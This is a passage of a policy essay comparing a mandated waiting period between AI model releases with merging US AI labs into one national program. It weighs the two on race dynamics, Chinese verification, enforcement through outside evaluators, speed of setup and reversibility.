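A merger would do more than a waiting period to end domestic rivalry. Under a waiting period, labs would still compete for each other's researchers, for investors and for customers, and each would want to have its next model ready first. A law can deal directly with skipped tests and with AI that speeds up its own development. But if most of the harm comes from the general pace that competition sets, the law would also have to limit computing power or capabilities.

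China would have less reason to fear a law that slowed American labs than a national program that held all the labs' chips. Chinese officials might doubt that the law worked, but they could watch for longer gaps between American releases, and outside evaluators could eventually share some of their findings. Convincing those officials would be harder if a merged program slowed down in secret.

The two approaches are more evenly matched on enforcement. The director of a merged program could stop every team with one order, while regulators would have to find violations at five companies with money and good lawyers. But those companies would have reason to report each other, and an outside evaluator can contradict the people being checked. A merged program could also admit outside evaluators, though it might cite secrecy to keep them out.

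Pacing would also be quicker to start than a merger. Lifland and colleagues think the government could require it with little preparation, whereas NASA took 21 months to absorb its main parts. If a waiting period failed, Congress could lengthen it, add limits on computing power or merge the labs. Undoing a merger would mean dividing staff, chips and models among new companies, which would start with the same secrets and nearly equal capabilities.

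That flexibility is also a weakness, since a Congress frightened by a strong Chinese model could repeal a waiting period when it was most needed. But the leaders of a merged program would feel the same fear, and they could speed up without a vote. Trump has resisted new safety rules, and his administration has refused to help the labs slow down together. A merger under a government with those views would probably not slow them down either.
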